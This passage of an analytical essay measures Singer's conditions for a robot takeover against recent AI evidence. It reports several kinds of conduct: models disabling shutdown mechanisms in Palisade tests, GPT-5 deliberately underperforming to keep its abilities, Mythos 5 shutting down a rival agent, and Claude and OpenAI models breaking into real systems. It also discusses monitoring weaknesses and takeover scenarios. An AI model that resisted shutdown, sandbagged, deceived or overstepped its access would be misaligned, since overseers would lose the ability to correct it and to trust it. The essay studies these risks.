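| Intelligence above the human level, without human qualities such as empathy or ethics | Such intelligence was possible but not certain, and some researchers were trying to give machines good qualities |
| The ability to fuel, repair and reproduce without people | The Global Hawk spy drone could take off, search for 24 hours and land by itself, but people had to refuel and repair it |
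| No working human override | People who grew up on *Terminator* films would presumably see the use of fail-safes |

Singer also raised the main objection to his own list, which is that a superintelligent machine could find a way around each barrier. In the films, the computer Skynet blackmails people into doing work it can't do itself. If this is right, intelligence is the most important condition, because a machine far enough ahead of people could bring about the others.

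### Do AI models try to keep themselves running?

Singer's point about robots still applies to most weapons. An attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target, so nobody would want to give it a survival instinct. But software that directs a fleet of drones is not destroyed with them. Companies also train language models to finish long tasks, which gives the models Omohundro's reason to resist being switched off.

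Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested for such resistance in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when their instructions told them not to interfere. In some versions of the test, they did so in up to 97% of runs.

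Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the models resisted shutdown because the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. When they repeated an early version of the test and told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade also used clearer instructions in later tests and still found some resistance, but the amount depended heavily on the wording.

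The models may have misread their orders or given more weight to the task than to obedience, and neither explanation requires a fear of death. Clearer orders would solve the first problem but might not be enough to solve the second.

Other tests examine whether a model protects its goals. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 deliberately doing badly on a test to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 deceived people less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and its behaviour depended heavily on the goal in its instructions. Some instructions told it that it had only one goal. In those cases, much of its motivation came from what Apollo Research had told it, but an officer could have the same effect by telling a system to complete its mission no matter what.

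Apollo's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that misunderstood what its developers wanted might resist their attempts to correct the misunderstanding. However, a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does.

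Claude Mythos 5 also shut down a rival in an Anthropic experiment where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. The experimenters had designed the situation to draw out dangerous behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (behaviour that goes against what people intend) from "very low" to "low".

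### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the models had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) interprets the attack as a sign that models put a good score ahead of their designers' wishes. On this reading, the models had learned the wrong goal, like the program that put a bucket over its head, but weren't seeking power for its own sake.

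Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected them by mistake. A model that believes it is in a simulation does not know it is breaking into real systems, so these cases are weak evidence of a hostile motive. Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress and blamed the faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi).

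Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who say they have no expertise in AI, finds little evidence in the Hugging Face case that models act of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The essay fairly answers people who talk about machine desires, but it doesn't settle whether a takeover is possible, because Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such desires.

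All these results are hard to interpret because models often recognize when they are being tested. METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. A model that spots a test might behave better than it otherwise would, making the results too reassuring, or it might take the test for fiction and play along, making them too alarming. OpenAI raises another possibility, that a model could recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous orders but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

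The tests therefore show that models sometimes protect a task or a goal when doing so conflicts with what people want. They give little sign of a wish for power that persists across situations, but they can't rule one out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

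### How intelligent the best models are

Singer's robot vacuum cleaner could not work out how to get out from under his sofa, but he told TechRadar in *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'* that human-level machine intelligence might come sooner than most people expected. He was right to allow for this. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mother Jones describes the best models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could recreate some complex computer programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks.

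The models are much less reliable at some other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how well coding agents did the company's own research tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the study. A machine trying to seize power would need many skills at once, so its worst abilities could matter more than its best.

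The second half of the condition is that the machines must lack good human qualities. Today's models have learned a great deal about human ethics. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 refused some tasks because it judged them unethical, and sometimes argued about tasks it was allowed to do. Anthropic worries that such judgements make a model's behaviour harder to predict. Mythos 5 also shut down its rival in the other test, so its ethics are evidently not dependable.

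A model with strong ethics could also be difficult to control. Most people would welcome a drone program that refused to bomb a hospital, but one that refused to defend a city because it disapproved of the war would be taking a decision away from the government. Ethics probably offers some protection against a takeover, as Singer's list implies, but a machine that is sure it knows better than its operators might seize power for their own good.

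### How much AI speeds up its own development

If AI can improve itself quickly enough, its remaining weaknesses may not last long. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

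OpenAI found a much smaller change than the doubling at Anthropic. On an index that combines many tests, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI had measured for the leading models since late 2024.

Some of the gap may come from how the two organizations measured progress. METR counted Anthropic's unreleased models and acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without starting a cycle in which each improvement causes the next.

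METR's figure is also hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the work harder to check but said publishing the evidence could help other companies go faster.

People still direct the research at both companies. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training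 by itself.

### Waiting for experiments

Anthropic employees told METR in informal polls that the company's best model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's progress would not be 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

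Let w be the share of research time that AI can speed up, and s how many times faster that part becomes. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (w/s + 1 − w)

If AI makes 60% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 40%, the experiments, unchanged, the work as a whole goes 1/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 2.2, times faster. This is close to METR's estimate, although the 60% is an invented figure. Even infinitely fast AI would make the whole only 2.5 times faster, because the experiments would still take as long as before.

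AI could also shorten the wait, for example by choosing better experiments or finding ways to train a model with less computing power. That would raise w and move the limit. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at judging which ideas are worth testing, but one of them was not at all sure that this would last.

Chips and money also limit progress. Mother Jones notes that recent progress came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so better methods can evidently speed up progress too. But this does not show that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing. METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in computing power, data or research methods in the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because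 its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that machines would seek power, had already argued against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He pointed out that good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

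The reply is that AI can supply the extra researchers. Suppose that each doubling of machine intelligence takes r times as much research as the one before, and that the improved machines can do m times as much research in a year. The time for each doubling then changes by a factor of

r/m

If r is 2 and m is 3, each doubling takes two thirds as long as the last and progress explodes, whereas if r is 3 and m is 2, each takes one and a half times as long and progress slows down. The dispute over the exponent in the earlier growth equations is about which of these happens, and we can't settle it just from the fact that ideas get harder to find.

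OpenAI's figures partly support Thorstad. The work agents did for each researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, yet the company's models improved only slightly faster than the earlier trend. But much of this increase is recent, and its effect may appear only in later models. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's.

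Thorstad also argued that computing power has grown exponentially while performance on tasks such as chess has improved roughly linearly, so even an explosion in hardware would bring only steady gains in intelligence. But whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring the ability to outwit a government.

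His broadest point was that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters had not provided. There is more evidence now than in 2024, but people disagree about what it implies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on tidy tests, and that the length of task AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities useful for AI research are rising fast but becoming harder to measure. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that AI might improve itself without human help in less than a year.

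Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls that timescale an outlier even among researchers who fear a takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

Singer's condition about intelligence could be met without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people, but machines could also pass people gradually, in one skill after another, as they have already done in mathematics. The speed determines how long people have to notice and respond. Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen* reports a different version of Singer's list, in which the machines also have to take people by surprise.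 Singer expected someone to push back at each stage on the way to superintelligence, but admitted that the last stages might go too fast for people to see.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown of AI development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled came out two months later. So far, these warnings have not led to an agreed response strong enough to stop the acceleration.

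### What machines still need from people

Singer's example of the Global Hawk still holds. Drones in Ukraine can finish an attack without an operator, but people build them, attach the explosives, charge the batteries and carry them to the launch site. Ground robots now bring some of the supplies to the front, though human crews load and repair them. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia used an imported computer module, which drones could not have made themselves.

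The software can reproduce more easily. A language model is a file that can be copied in minutes, but each copy needs chips and other working hardware, electricity and cooling to run. People still supply all of these.

A data centre could nevertheless run for quite a while without technicians. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It attributed about 78% of them, or about six a day, to hardware. If each of these faults had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost 2% of the chips in that time and about 13% in a year. Software handled nearly all the interruptions with little help from staff, so the machine could have kept working around its broken parts.

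Electricity is a more immediate weakness. A data centre needs a constant supply, and its backup generators run out of fuel. Power stations need crews, spare parts and fuel deliveries, and people have to repair the lines that storms bring down. If people stopped doing this work, power failures would probably stop the machines long before their chips wore out.

Replacing the chips would be harder still. Robots already carry silicon wafers around chip factories, but engineers keep the equipment running. The machines that print the finest patterns come from ASML, a Dutch company, and contain about 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. To reproduce without people, an AI would need robots far more capable than those of 2026, able to run the chip factory and the mines, chemical plants and workshops that supply it.

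### Whether people can still switch the machines off

Singer expected designers to include an off switch, and most have. But he told Gizmodo that a weapon's switch should not be too easy to use, because an enemy such as Osama bin Laden could then reach around the robot's back and turn it off. The later V2U drones have no radio, so nobody can recall them. They can do great harm in one flight, but they could not sustain a takeover, because they soon explode or run out of battery.

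AI companies can still stop a model that runs in their own data centres. At OpenAI, people decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. This is good evidence that the people in charge can still intervene when they know something is wrong.

The people who can shut a model down do not always know when they should. One of the four break-ins by Claude models happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. An off switch would have worked in January, but nobody knew of a reason to use it. After finding the break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

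Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour.

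If Anthropic's safeguards hold only because models are still too weak to defeat them, they may fail as models improve. If the models of July 2026 were two years of ordinary progress away from being able to defeat the safeguards, doubling the speed of progress would cut that to one year, unless the safeguards also improved.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

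METR published a second assessment in November, after getting much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

More capable AI could also improve the safeguards by helping people read records and look for faults. Anthropic has already used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that its first search flagged. Such checking helps only if the model doing it is trustworthy. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand more about how people monitor them than researchers believe.

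### Whether a takeover would need all four conditions

People could give a machine the goal of seizing power, so it would not have to develop that goal itself. If a general ordered a system to seize the capital, for example, the system might then refuse to give it back. The machine also would not have to be more intelligent than everyone in every respect. Thousands of copies working day and night could be a serious opponent even if each were only about as able as a good officer.

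Independence from people seems the least necessary of the four conditions. Dictators depend on other people for food and electricity, and they get enough people to work for them by paying, frightening or persuading them. A machine with money and persuasive skill might find such people too, as Skynet did through blackmail. Its dependence on people would then protect humanity only if those people knew they were working for a machine and could refuse together.

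Nor do people have to lose the off switch. They only have to become unwilling to use it. Suppose that officials suspect that a system is hostile. Let p be the chance that they are right, L the loss if it is hostile and they leave it on, and K the cost of switching it off. On average, they do better to switch it off when

p > K/L

If shutting the system down does 1 unit of harm and a takeover does 100, people should shut it down as soon as the chance of a takeover is above 1%. If the same system also runs the air defences, the hospitals and the electricity grid, a shutdown might do 40 units of harm, and they would wait until the chance was above 40%, even though the switch is the same. A machine that meant harm would therefore gain from being useful, but people would come to depend in the same way on a useful machine that meant no harm.

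Singer doubted his own list for a similar reason. He ended his essay by asking why machines would ever need to plot a takeover "when we already can't do anything important without them". He describes a handover, but it could still take away the protection the override is supposed to give. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude is a small example of this dependence.

The conditions are therefore useful for judging how close the world is to a complete takeover, in which machines rule and need no people, but people could be unsafe even if the conditions are not met.

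| Singer's condition | Verdict in late 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to survive or gain power | Partly met | The same unintended goal turning up across many situations, including ones that a model does not take for a test |
| Intelligence above the human level, without human ethics | Partly met | Reliable superiority in planning, persuasion and practical work, together with ethics that fail under pressure |
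| The ability to fuel, repair and reproduce without people | Unmet | Robots that can run power stations and chip factories, and the industries that supply them |
| No working human override | Unmet | A model that can defeat its safeguards, or dependence so deep that nobody dares to shut it down |
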